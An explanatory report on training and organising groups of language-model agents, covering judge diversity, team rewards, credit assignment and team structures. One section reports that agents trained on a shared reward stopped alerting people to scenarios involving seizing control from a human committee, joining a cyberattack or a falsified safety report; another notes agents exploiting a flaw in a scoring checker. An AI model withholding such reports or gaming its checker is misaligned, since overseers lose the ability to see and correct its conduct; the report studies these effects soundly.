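Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories in their contexts and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

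Changing the instructions alone may do little. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers or made the models' output more random, the panel still counted as about 2.2 judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9. Instructions seem to matter more when agents solve a problem than when they judge one. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different personas and had them vote on school mathematics problems, which raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4 percentage points. Giving agents different information, as Cursor did with its reviewers, may help more if they share what they find.

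Using different models can have a larger effect. Yang and colleagues report that, across seven benchmarks, two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. But their models were small, and one of their main comparisons was between a mixture of three models and the average of the three used separately. A mixture can beat that average and still do worse than the best of the three. In Kohli's study, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on every set of questions. Mixing is therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't know which model is best.

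Teams also benefit when their models have different weaknesses. In the flag game, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate alone, but the best teams of eight included both. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece of flag it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that its piece ruled out. But when the evidence was ambiguous, GPT-5.4 was better at considering other countries that could fit, instead of repeating what it had heard.

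Among current models, much of the available independence comes from weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. This added independence did not always make the panel more accurate. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves. On a second set of comparisons, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

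Hossain and colleagues suggest testing judges on a small set of examples with known answers before deciding how to combine their votes. For the ticket program, the developer could test the reviewers on past changes with known faults to see which of them miss the same faults. Evidence from outside the models can help too. The railway's sales records from a leap year would expose the mistake about 29 February, even if every agent had overlooked it.

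## Can agents be trained to serve the goal of the whole group?

Copies of one model share its bad habits, but they would also share any good habits it learned in training. A developer could try to instil good habits with a team reward, which gives every agent the same score based on the whole group's result. An agent that overwrites a teammate's code or floods a shared queue then lowers its own reward too. Economists have long known that sharing a result is a poor incentive in large teams of people, but the reason mostly doesn't apply to agents.

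### Why people in a team hold back

Holmström's 1982 paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* considers people who produce something together and share the proceeds. Suppose a team's output equals the total effort of its members, and an effort of e costs a member e²/2. The team's net gain from each member is e − e²/2, which is highest at e = 1.

If n members share the output equally, each keeps only 1/n of what their own effort adds. A member who puts in effort e, at a cost of e²/2, gains e/n − e²/2, which is highest at e = 1/n. In a team of ten, each member supplies a tenth of the efficient effort, so the team produces 1 instead of 10. After subtracting the cost of effort, their total gain is 0.95 instead of 5.

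Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output among the members solves this if their shares must add up to exactly the total. Paying each of ten people the full value of what they add would take ten units for every extra unit of output. He proposed an outside owner who pays the members only if their total output reaches a target.

### A reward that is free to copy

A trainer doesn't face this limit, because a reward in training is a number used to adjust a model's parameters, not a sum of money. The trainer can give all 100 agents the full team reward, so an agent that adds one unit to the result receives a full unit. An agent also gains nothing by holding back effort, unless the trainer penalizes it for using tokens.

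But each agent's reward now depends on 99 other agents too. Suppose the agents' contributions vary independently, each with variance σ². The team reward is their sum, so its variance is nσ². One agent's contribution has a covariance of σ² with the team reward, and the correlation between them is

σ² / (σ × σ√n) = 1/√n

With 100 agents, the correlation between an agent's own work and its reward is 0.1, so its work explains only 1% of the variation in its reward. Distinguishing the correlation from chance takes about 4n runs for n agents, which is 400 runs for 100 agents and 40,000 for 10,000. Working out how much each agent contributed is called credit assignment.

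The agents usually share one set of parameters, which helps because each agent's noisy signal goes into the same update, and averaging 100 of them cuts the noise to a tenth. In this simple analysis, a run with 100 agents teaches the model about as much as a run with one, but uses 100 times as many tokens. Averaging also does little for skills that only one agent needs, such as the planner's.

### What would the group have done without this agent?

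The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a more precise signal, which Amato describes under the name difference rewards. If G is the group's result, agent i receives

D_i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so anything the agent does to raise its own reward raises the group's result by the same amount, as with a team reward. But the subtraction also removes much of the noise. If contributions simply add up, the other agents' work cancels out and D_i is exactly what agent i contributed. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* says that team rewards usually handle this noise poorly, "especially in large collectives". *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version of this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if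 he had never been born.

Suppose two agents on the ticket program both write the same refund calculator. The calculator is worth 10 and each agent uses tokens worth 2, so the group's result is 10 − 4 = 6. With only one of the agents, it would be 10 − 2 = 8. Each agent's difference reward is therefore 6 − 8 = −2, a loss equal to the value of the tokens it wasted. If one of them writes a seat map worth 6 instead, the group's result rises by 6 to 12, and that agent's difference reward also rises by 6, to 12 − 8 = 4.

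*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives the general rule for jobs whose values add up, which is to credit an agent only for what it alone secures. An agent whose removal would leave the result no worse gets zero or less, so the rule in effect applies the test for wasted compute to a whole agent.

But both agents get −2, although only one of them should stop. Two copies of one model might both stop, leaving the calculator unwritten. If they can't communicate and have to behave alike, their best option is for each to write it with a probability of 80%. Both then write it 64% of the time, and neither does 4% of the time. Even with a perfect reward, the agents will keep duplicating work this way until they have some way to settle who does what.

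The second term is also hard to measure. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calculates it by removing an agent's effects and leaving everything else unchanged. If the developer deletes one agent's payment code from the finished ticket program, the program fails, and that agent appears to deserve nearly all the credit. In a fresh run with the other 99 agents, one of them would probably have written the payment code. Fresh runs would assign credit more fairly, but a group of 100 needs 100 of them. Agents also act a little differently each time, so the difference between two runs may be due more to chance than to the missing agent.

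### A fair share can be a bad incentive

Difference rewards don't necessarily add up to the group's result. For the refund calculator they total −4, although the group gained 6. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole result among the members. Each agent's share is the average of what it adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over every possible order. For the refund calculator, the first agent to join adds 8 and the second adds −2, so each receives 3.

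That encourages the duplication, although it seems fair. An agent gets 3 for writing the second copy of the calculator and 0 for doing nothing, so both agents keep writing it even though the group would be better off if one stopped.

Shapley values also take a huge amount of computation, because the trainer has to know how every possible subgroup would have done. Ten agents form 1,024 subgroups, and 100 agents form about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Sampling a few of the orders in which agents could join the group reduces the number of runs, but even 50 random orders of 100 agents would take about 5,000.

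### Predicting the alternative

A trained model can predict what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which avoids the extra runs. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster et al., 2017) uses a "critic", a model that sees all the agents' actions during training and predicts the team's reward. For each agent, the critic predicts the reward for every action the agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions unchanged. The trainer averages these predictions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each action, and subtracts the average from the prediction for the action the agent took.

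Suppose an agent can write the seat map, duplicate the calculator or send a status report. The critic predicts team rewards of 16, 10 and 10 for these actions, which the agent chooses with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The baseline is the weighted average of the rewards, 3.2 + 5 + 3 = 11.2. Writing the seat map therefore scores 16 − 11.2 = +4.8, and either alternative scores 10 − 11.2 = −1.2, regardless of what the other agents achieved.

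Foerster and colleagues tested this in battles from the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit. Their agents learned faster and performed better by the end of training than those trained with other methods of the same type. The researchers left large groups to future work because the critic becomes harder to train with more agents. Language models add another difficulty, since nobody can list every message an agent might have written.

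Careful credit assignment may also be less necessary than it seems. *Avalon-M1* cites two later studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which agents trained only on the team reward matched methods built for credit assignment on StarCraft tasks. Those teams were far smaller than the groups AI developers now run.

### What developers train today

In August 2025, almost all coordination between language models came from hand-written instructions. For example, the prompt for Claude Research specified how many agents to start for each kind of task. Epoch AI predicted that developers would replace such prompts with training, so that models would learn not to start 50 agents on a simple job.

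Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trains only the planner in its Kimi K2.5 model, which learns to divide up work while the workers' parameters stay frozen. According to *Avalon-M1*, Moonshot chose this because training all the agents at once made learning unstable and made it unclear which agents were responsible for a result. If the planner and the workers both change, a bad result could come from a worse plan or from worse work. Freezing the workers removes that ambiguity, but it also means they never use the group's result to learn when to ask a question or how to share a file.

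Kimi's planner also gets credit based on "critical steps", the steps on the longest chain of work. Suppose it divides 40 steps among four workers. If each takes ten, the longest chain is ten steps. If one worker takes 37 and the others take one each, the longest chain is 37 steps, and the planner gets little credit for using four workers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this as a penalty for work that only looks parallel. Moonshot reports groups of up to 100 workers with K2.5 and 300 with its successor K2.6, but outsiders can't reproduce the training from what Moonshot has published.

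OpenAI discloses less about the models it trains alongside other agents. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI gives these models messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. OpenAI's Noam Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". He said it eventually worked mainly because the models became more general and powerful, but didn't explain how OpenAI divides credit among agents.

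DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trains its V4.1-Flash model with a team reward that includes a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. The collaboration bonus carries the usual risk of rewarding a proxy, since agents could earn it by talking more without working together better.

### One signal for nine agents

The most detailed public account is *Avalon-M1*, from the company General Reasoning, which tried the simplest option. One agent acts as CEO and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same 120-billion-parameter model. They share files and a message board with topic channels. Each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all, and can read the complete record of any teammate's work.

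For each task, the trainers run 16 groups and compare each group's score with the average. If a group beats the average, training makes everything its agents wrote more likely, so a pointless status report gets the same credit as the code that passed the tests. If a group scores below average, training makes everything its agents wrote less likely, including the best agent's work. Useless habits become less common only because, over many runs, they appear more often in the groups that score badly. General Reasoning trained the model this way for 200 steps, on tasks from 147 environments, such as rebuilding software in another programming language or betting on sports.

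A team reward alone doesn't encourage agents to work in parallel, because a lone agent that takes ten times as long can get the same score. The trainers therefore set a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and scored whatever the group had achieved by then. With a deadline, delegating and sending messages raise the score only if they help the group get more done in time.

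This discourages wasted time more than wasted compute. The trainers don't penalise token use, so a group that uses twice as many tokens to reach the same score by the deadline gets the same reward. They do penalise groups that hire fewer specialists than allowed, so that the model practises working in a group. Training like this does little to teach an agent to recognise when a job needs only one agent.

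### What the extra agents added

Training improved the groups' performance on tasks they had not practised. Their average score over 16 benchmarks and four limits on group size rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, a CEO with up to eight specialists outperformed the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by 3.6 percentage points on average. Two other models did worse in groups than alone on 12 of the 16, though this may be because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

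The groups also used far more tokens than a lone agent. General Reasoning therefore made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the group. In another comparison, eight agents worked separately and a selector running on the same model chose one of their answers.

| Benchmark | One agent | CEO and up to eight specialists | One agent, as many tokens as the group | Eight separate agents and a selector |
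|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp (web research, internal version) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

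On the 11 benchmarks where the group beat a single agent, letting one agent think longer produced about four fifths of the group's gain. Including the three benchmarks where the group lost raises that share to about nine tenths, based on the published scores. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra tokens, which a single agent could have used without any teamwork.

The group did best where agents had to divide the work or combine their findings, as on JobBench. Separate agents did better on BrowseComp, where one success in eight attempts is enough if the selector recognises it. Adding specialists didn't always help. The score on mathematical proofs was 45.2% with up to four specialists and 39.0% with up to eight. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score fell from 35.3% with two to 23.5% with eight, a difference of only six tasks out of 51.

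The group's clearer advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as one agent with the same number of tokens, and just over half as long as the separate agents. For a mathematical proof, it took 48 minutes, compared with 132 for the single agent. General Reasoning calculated these times from fixed token speeds and the measured running time of tools, so that busy servers wouldn't distort the comparison. The deadline in training had rewarded speed, so we would expect this result if the training worked.

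The study shows that one shared signal can be enough to improve groups of nine, which Moonshot's reasons for freezing its workers had put in doubt. It doesn't show that training for teamwork beats ordinary training, because General Reasoning lacked the compute to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. The study also reports no run with individual credit or without the deadline, so we can't tell how much either choice mattered. General Reasoning is unsure that the method would work with hundreds of agents, because longer jobs and larger groups both add noise to the shared signal.

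### How the groups reorganised themselves

Over the 200 steps, the CEO agents hired more agents for "lead" roles, such as Lead Engineer, in tasks that involved building software. These leads made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. Unlike typical middle managers, they made twice as many calls to tools for building as the other specialists did, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The others read the lead's record 15 times as often as one another's, and the CEO relied on it to follow the team's progress.

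Plans changed in the same direction. Early on, 71% of plans split the program into components and gave each to a different agent. By the end, 36% did, while the share that had one agent build most of the program and others test and review it rose from 22% to 49%. That arrangement avoids many of the conflicts caused by several agents changing the same code.

The share of groups with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Some reviews were useful. In one mathematics task, a reviewer found a counterexample to a teammate's claim, and the group submitted another agent's proof and got full marks. In a betting task, an analyst tested a model that had seemed profitable and found that it lost money, so the CEO stopped the betting. But another reviewer wrongly changed a chemical structure that had been correct. Unlike the reviewers in McEntire's pipeline, these reviewers weren't rewarded for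 objecting, but the paper doesn't report how often their objections were right.

Lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, and the text in shared channels grew as that number to the power 1.55. Going from one specialist to eight would therefore mean 2.3 times as much code and 25 times as much channel text. The comparison exaggerates the waste somewhat, because many tasks had a fixed specification and gave extra agents no reason to write more code. On open-ended tasks, the exponent for code was 0.66. Leaving the CEO out of the count also lowers the exponents.

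Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and about 30% with eight. Groups that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average. Larger groups scored best when they spent 15–20% of their time coordinating, which suggests that many of them talked more than was useful. But harder tasks may require more discussion and also lead to lower scores, so the pattern doesn't prove that talking less would have helped. General Reasoning also didn't test whether the leads and reviews caused the higher scores.

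### Loyal to the group, quiet towards people

The agents did become more helpful to teammates. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help another rose from 10% to almost 60%.

That helpfulness carried over only partly to situations outside training. General Reasoning had the agents play a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all pay into a common pool but each player does better by keeping its money. They paid in 81% of their money after 100 training steps, 31% after 150 and about half by the end. When players could punish one another, they paid in at least 94% throughout. In another game, six of eight agents had to take a risk together to win a larger prize. The share willing to take it fell from 98% to 56%, which the agents said was because they were unsure what the others would do.

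General Reasoning also tested whether the agents would tell a person about a serious problem in three scenarios. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, which reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. In the third, they had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report. General Reasoning ran each scenario 30 times at every stage tested.

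| Scenario | Did agents take the harmful action? | Reporting after 50 steps | Reporting after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Never | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Cyberattack | Never | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| False safety report | At least 99% refused to sign | 68% of agents | 53% of agents |

The reporting rate for the false safety report fell to about 37% in the middle of training and then mostly recovered, so the lasting decline is in the other two scenarios. The agents generally still noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the human evaluators in nearly all runs until late in training, and in 70% at the end, but they stopped actually alerting them.

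General Reasoning suggests that this happened because training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the group. That explanation is plausible but untested. Other research has found that single agents also report less when their tasks are more complex, so we can't tell whether the shared reward was responsible without comparing the group to a single agent trained on the same tasks. General Reasoning plans to try rewarding agents for reporting to people. An agent working on the ticket program would then get credit for telling the railway about a fault in the refund code, even if reporting it leaves the group less time before its deadline.

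## How should a large group of agents be divided and led?

Training changes how agents behave in a group, but a developer also has to decide how to arrange them. A hundred agents can make 100 separate attempts, work as one team, or split into smaller teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* compared the first two arrangements with ten separate teams of ten, and the teams of ten usually won.

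### Ten teams of ten

The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked on 12 tasks for up to 12 hours each. The tasks included writing proofs that a computer can check, speeding up code for graphics chips (GPUs) and tracing groundwater pollution to its source. A program scored the agents' work on every task. The teams had no hierarchy or assigned roles. Each post on a team's forum automatically showed its author's best score so far, and a team's score was the best score any member achieved.

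The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and the average gain over all 12 was 27%. More than half of that average comes from the proof task, where the best team filled in 54.8% of the gaps and the best independent agent filled in 19.0%. Without that task, the average gain is 12%.

The teams did worse than independent agents on the other two tasks, scoring about 2% lower at choosing which data to label for training a model and 8% lower at writing fast text-generation code for a GPU. On the GPU task, most attempts failed for hours, so team members had little to share.

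The researchers also ran a single team of 100 on four of the tasks. Ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher on all four, and on two of them the big team did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. The evidence is thin because each task had only one or two runs with 100 members. The forum may also have hindered big teams, since its index showed only unread posts and the newest 100 titles out of thousands. Ten isn't always the best team size, since on one task two teams of 50 both got a perfect score.

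### Why separate teams help

The best of several attempts depends on how good the average attempt is and how much the attempts vary. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is then μ + σZ, where Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of N scores is μ plus σ times the highest of N such draws, so on average

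expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the average highest value among N draws. The chance that all N draws fall below some value z is Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the chance for one draw, and a(N) follows from this. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Nine extra attempts add 1.54σ to the first, but going from 100 attempts to 200 adds only 0.24σ.

In the task called Graph Node Classification, agents write a program that labels the points in a network. A single agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten scored 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts

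100 independent agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82

ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. In the prediction, the teams gain about 27 points from a higher average and lose about 16 from making fewer, less varied attempts. A team of 100 makes only one attempt, and a(1) is 0, so it would have to average 92 to match the ten teams.

The teams' higher average came partly from sharing. One team of ten averaged 79.0 on this task, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. With teams of two, sharing added nothing. In larger groups, sharing can also reduce the variety of solutions. In one nine-agent run on the pollution task, one agent submitted a new best answer, and six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes. If 100 agents copied one another that quickly, they might soon all be refining the same solution.

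### Where the formula goes wrong

The table compares the best of ten teams with the best of 100 independent agents. The first percentage is how much higher or lower the teams scored, and the second is the difference the formula predicts.

| Task | 100 agents | Ten teams | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proofs | 19.0 | 54.8 | +188% | +223% |
| Fast attention code for a GPU | 11.8 | 16.5 | +40% | +1% |
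| Fast image-model code for a GPU | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32% | +13% |
| Tracing groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22% | +10% |
| Graph Node Classification | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17% | +13% |
| Exploiting a browser flaw | 6.0 | 7.0 | +17% | +21% |
| Balancing load between processors | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9% | +6% |
| Inferring underground structure from gravity | 33.1 | 34.6 | +5% | −1% |
| Designing a stiff beam | 11.5 | 11.7 | +2% | −17% |
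| Placing advertisements on a grid | 77.3 | 77.8 | +1% | −28% |
| Choosing data to label | 0.560 | 0.550 | −2% | −16% |
| Fast text-generation code for a GPU | 2.36 | 2.16 | −8% | −7% |

The formula predicts the wrong winner on three tasks: gravity, the beam and the advertisements. On the advertisements, some independent agents failed badly, which raised their standard deviation to 17.9. The formula assumes that scores spread as far above the average as below it, so it predicts a best score of 107 on a scale that stops at 100. On the attention code, independent agents' scores clustered just below a ceiling of about 12, but the formula predicts a best score of 15.

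The measured figures are also uncertain. The researchers had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, so "the best of ten teams" is roughly the best team they happened to see. Comparisons with equal numbers of agents also didn't always use equal compute, because team members used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents. Correcting for this wouldn't change the result on Graph Node Classification, where the predicted best of even 200 independent agents is only 84.5.

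### A checker has to pick the winner

The gain from extra attempts disappears if nobody can tell which attempt is best. A developer who picked one of the ten teams at random could expect a score of 79 on Graph Node Classification instead of 92. Without scores, the result would probably be even lower, because team members also used them to decide whose ideas to copy.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* supports this point. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents can't reliably rank partial solutions, a team of two did better than one agent but no better than two agents working separately. Communication helped much more on a packing puzzle with a reliable score. Given three hours each, the best of 20 teams of three packed the pieces to an average density of 94.5%, while the best of 60 single agents reached 88.3%.

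In the winning team, one agent suggested placing each piece where it touches as many others as possible, but its own version was slow and barely improved the score. A teammate worked from the forum message to write a version fast enough to use. A third agent then improved the rule by counting contact with the walls of the box.

Picking the highest score can also reward an attempt that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the checker. In the study of parallel teams, the researchers had to exclude runs on two tasks because agents had exploited a known flaw in the scoring. On the ticket program, a checker can time the seat search and confirm that it finds the right seats, but whether passengers will find the seat map confusing is harder to check.

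### Stronger models gain less

The researchers repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model. The teams still won on three, though on one their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. Graph Node Classification and two other tasks became ties. Independent agents were slightly ahead on the proofs, and on the browser flaw both teams and independent agents eventually got the highest possible score. This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that a team adds less when a single agent already does well.

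A developer can also spend the money on a better model. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Qwen teams that cost as much as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents did better than those agents on four of eight tasks. On Graph Node Classification, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 83.0, slightly more than the best of 100 independent Qwen agents.

### When one agent takes charge

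The teams of ten had no leader. On three of the tasks, the researchers replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to nine others and collected their reports. Managed teams did worse than flat teams at every budget, and also worse than independent agents. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5.

According to the paper, the manager was a bottleneck because workers waited for it and could learn about one another's findings only through it. The test doesn't isolate the effect of management, since the managed workers also lost their forum and had orders not to start anything on their own. But the independent agents had no forum either and still beat the managed teams, so waiting for instructions, or getting poor ones, must have caused some of the harm.

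Flat teams could develop leaders but rarely did. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of 707 runs. In one of those runs, each agent could submit an answer only once every two minutes, so the leader organised a relay and told each teammate what to test next. The leader also made one agent wait, mostly idle, for about 50 minutes. The team came fourth of ten teams its size.

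Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested managers' common power to send work back for revision. Five agents with roles such as researcher, writer and manager produced reports on 43 gaming laptops. In one version, the manager could send work back up to twice per report, while in the other it could only comment.

AI judges rated the reports slightly more useful when the manager could only comment (4.72 out of 5) than when it could require revisions (4.62). The version with compulsory revisions used 51.5% more tokens. First drafts were about equally good in both versions. When the manager demanded changes, the writer kept most of its text and added hedging words such as "may" and "could". The increase in token use is much clearer than the loss of quality, because the ratings differed only slightly and two people who compared 20 pairs of reports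 often disagreed.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should order revisions only when it can verify something. Their experiment couldn't test this rule, because 85 of the 86 reports already had every technical specification right. The rule would help explain why other studies favour hierarchies. *OrgAgent* (2026), for example, organises agents into layers for governance, execution and compliance. According to Agachan and colleagues, it beat flat teams on reading comprehension and questions that require linking several facts, where a manager can easily check a short answer.

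A leader may also help by stopping a group from settling too early. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) tested teams of five agents running on Llama 4 Scout on social reasoning questions. Flat teams scored 44.0%, while teams with either of two kinds of leader that encouraged exploration scored about 50%. The paper links the gain to unreliable first answers. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, no kind of leader added more than 2.4 percentage points.

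### Letting agents choose their own roles

Agents can also divide the work without a manager. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four ways of doing so on invented business tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The table gives scores from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Method | How agents decide what to do | Score |
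|---|---|---|
| Sequential | They act in a fixed order, see all the work finished so far, and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to all the others | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | They announce their plans all at once, then decide | 0.510 |
| Shared | They all decide at once, knowing only who did what on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The sequential method scored 44% higher than full autonomy. In a later test with groups of 16 agents and three stronger models, it scored 12% to 14% higher than using a coordinator. Dochkina credits the combination of a fixed order and a free choice of roles, but the order probably matters more. In a separate test, choosing their own roles slightly helped agents running on one of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but made agents running on another, GLM-5, 9.6% worse. GLM-5 still did 12% better with the sequential method than with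 a coordinator.

An agent that can read its colleagues' finished work doesn't have to guess what they will do. But the agents take turns, so a sequence of 100 would be slow. Other AI models scored all the work, and the main comparisons didn't include a single agent with the same number of tokens. Adding agents also did little to improve scores. On the easiest tasks, groups of 256 scored about the same as groups of 64 but cost 4.6 times as much, and about 45% of the agents in the larger groups did not take part.

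### Why naming a CEO changed little

Anthropic tried three prompts in its game-building experiment. In one, it told the agents only to form teams and work together. In another, it listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, it made one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, but this is only weak evidence that structure doesn't matter. All the games were bad, so somewhat better organisation might not have shown in the results. A title in a prompt may also change very little about how a group works. Anthropic doesn't describe any way for the CEO to enforce its assignments or to stop an agent from changing another agent's files.

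Changing prompts also seems to help less as groups grow. In *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), automatically optimising the agents' prompts raised scores by an average of 2.4 percentage points with two agents but lowered them by 2.1 with ten. The effect depended on how the agents were connected, and one decentralised team of ten still gained three points.

### When a planner is worth having

Cursor's planners succeeded with hundreds of workers, even though the manager in the Qwen test made its teams worse. One reason is that Cursor's workers all changed the same program, so the planners had to settle design questions for all of them. Each Qwen worker had its own copy of the task and could produce a complete answer, so two workers could make opposite choices without harm.

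Clear assignments help too. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but struggle to treat one another as long-lived colleagues. A worker with a self-contained assignment is close to such a tool. A worker whose assignment keeps depending on what others are doing needs either a way to ask them or a planner that keeps up with every change.

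The strength of the planner's model also matters, because a planner's mistake can waste the work of every agent below it. The Qwen manager ran on the same small model as its workers, while some of Cursor's best runs used a stronger model for planning. The Qwen study didn't test a stronger manager, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the manager's weak model rather than from having a manager at all.

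If a group needs several planners, the shape of the hierarchy may also affect how well the group performs. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares hierarchies of agents with physical or simulated bodies. Hierarchies designed by people had the fewest layers, were the most evenly balanced and performed best. Those designed by a language model were deeper and more lopsided, though adding a critic improved both their shape and their performance. Shape may not explain the difference in performance, because the people may also have been better at assigning tasks to agents.

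### What to borrow from human organisations

Companies have long experience of dividing work, but some of their methods solve problems that agents don't have. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of agents can't simply copy the structure of the organisation it imitates. The paper counts an organisational principle as useful only if it raises expected performance on a set of tasks above a baseline. By this standard, a group with a CEO agent has to perform better than one without, and the measure of performance should include the tokens the CEO agent uses.

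*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) suggests asking what problem a human practice solves, and borrowing the practice only if agents have the same problem. By this test, a large group of agents needs a way to combine reports but doesn't need ranks, which companies also use to reward people and give them status.

Zhu also thinks software should enforce any rules that a developer borrows from companies. For example, many companies don't let employees approve their own expenses. The equivalent on the ticket program would be to let workers save code only in a temporary area, and to let only a reviewer move it into the finished program. This is more reliable than a prompt that tells workers to wait for approval, because a worker can overlook or misread a prompt.

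Xian and colleagues don't test their proposals, and the prototype Zhu built has been tried only on small samples. A strict approval rule could also cause the same delays that Cursor had when one agent merged all the agents' work.

### Choosing an arrangement for the ticket program

The evidence suggests different arrangements for different parts of the ticket program.

| Arrangement | When it fits | Example |
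|---|---|---|
| One agent | The steps depend on one another and the job fits in one context | Rewriting the refund rules |
| Independent attempts | The job is short, attempts vary and a checker can pick the best | Speeding up a small function |
| Several small flat teams | The problem is long and hard, discoveries are easy to reuse and a checker can score progress | Finding a much faster seat search |
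| A tree of planners and workers | The job is too big for one context and its parts have to fit together | Building the whole program |

The developer can combine them. A planner might direct the whole program, giving the refund rules to one agent and the seat search to ten small teams.

Small teams need enough time for their discoveries to give them an advantage. In the ARC-AGI-3 games in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, separate agents were ahead of teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. In another of the paper's tasks, a team of four agents had to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits. The team trailed separate agents for about the first hour of a 96-hour run but finished with a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent.

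The choice between separate agents and teams can also depend on how many agents are available. Suppose trial runs on the seat search give an average score of 43 for one agent and 55 for a team of ten, both with a standard deviation of 10. With 20 agents, the formula predicts a best score of about 62 for separate agents and 61 for two teams. With 100 agents, it predicts 68 for separate agents and 70 for ten teams. Teams score higher with 100 agents because the separate attempts they replace would have added little to the best score.

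A lead of one or two points in such a forecast is too small to rely on, because a few trial runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The developer should also look at the individual scores, because if the spread comes mostly from agents that crashed, extra attempts will raise the best score by less than the formula predicts.

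## How can spending be made to stop when progress stops?

A developer who puts ten small teams on the seat search also has to decide when to stop paying for them. The agents' activity is a poor guide because they keep writing code and messages whether or not the search gets faster. Cursor's paused database run made 70 times as many commits as the run that replaced it, so a developer who counted commits would have kept the wrong run.

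### More tokens, a few more experiments

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Naam argues that returns to AI activity diminish sharply. By his count, token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold.

The figures seem to come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Its text gives neither ratio, so Naam probably calculated them from the charts. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

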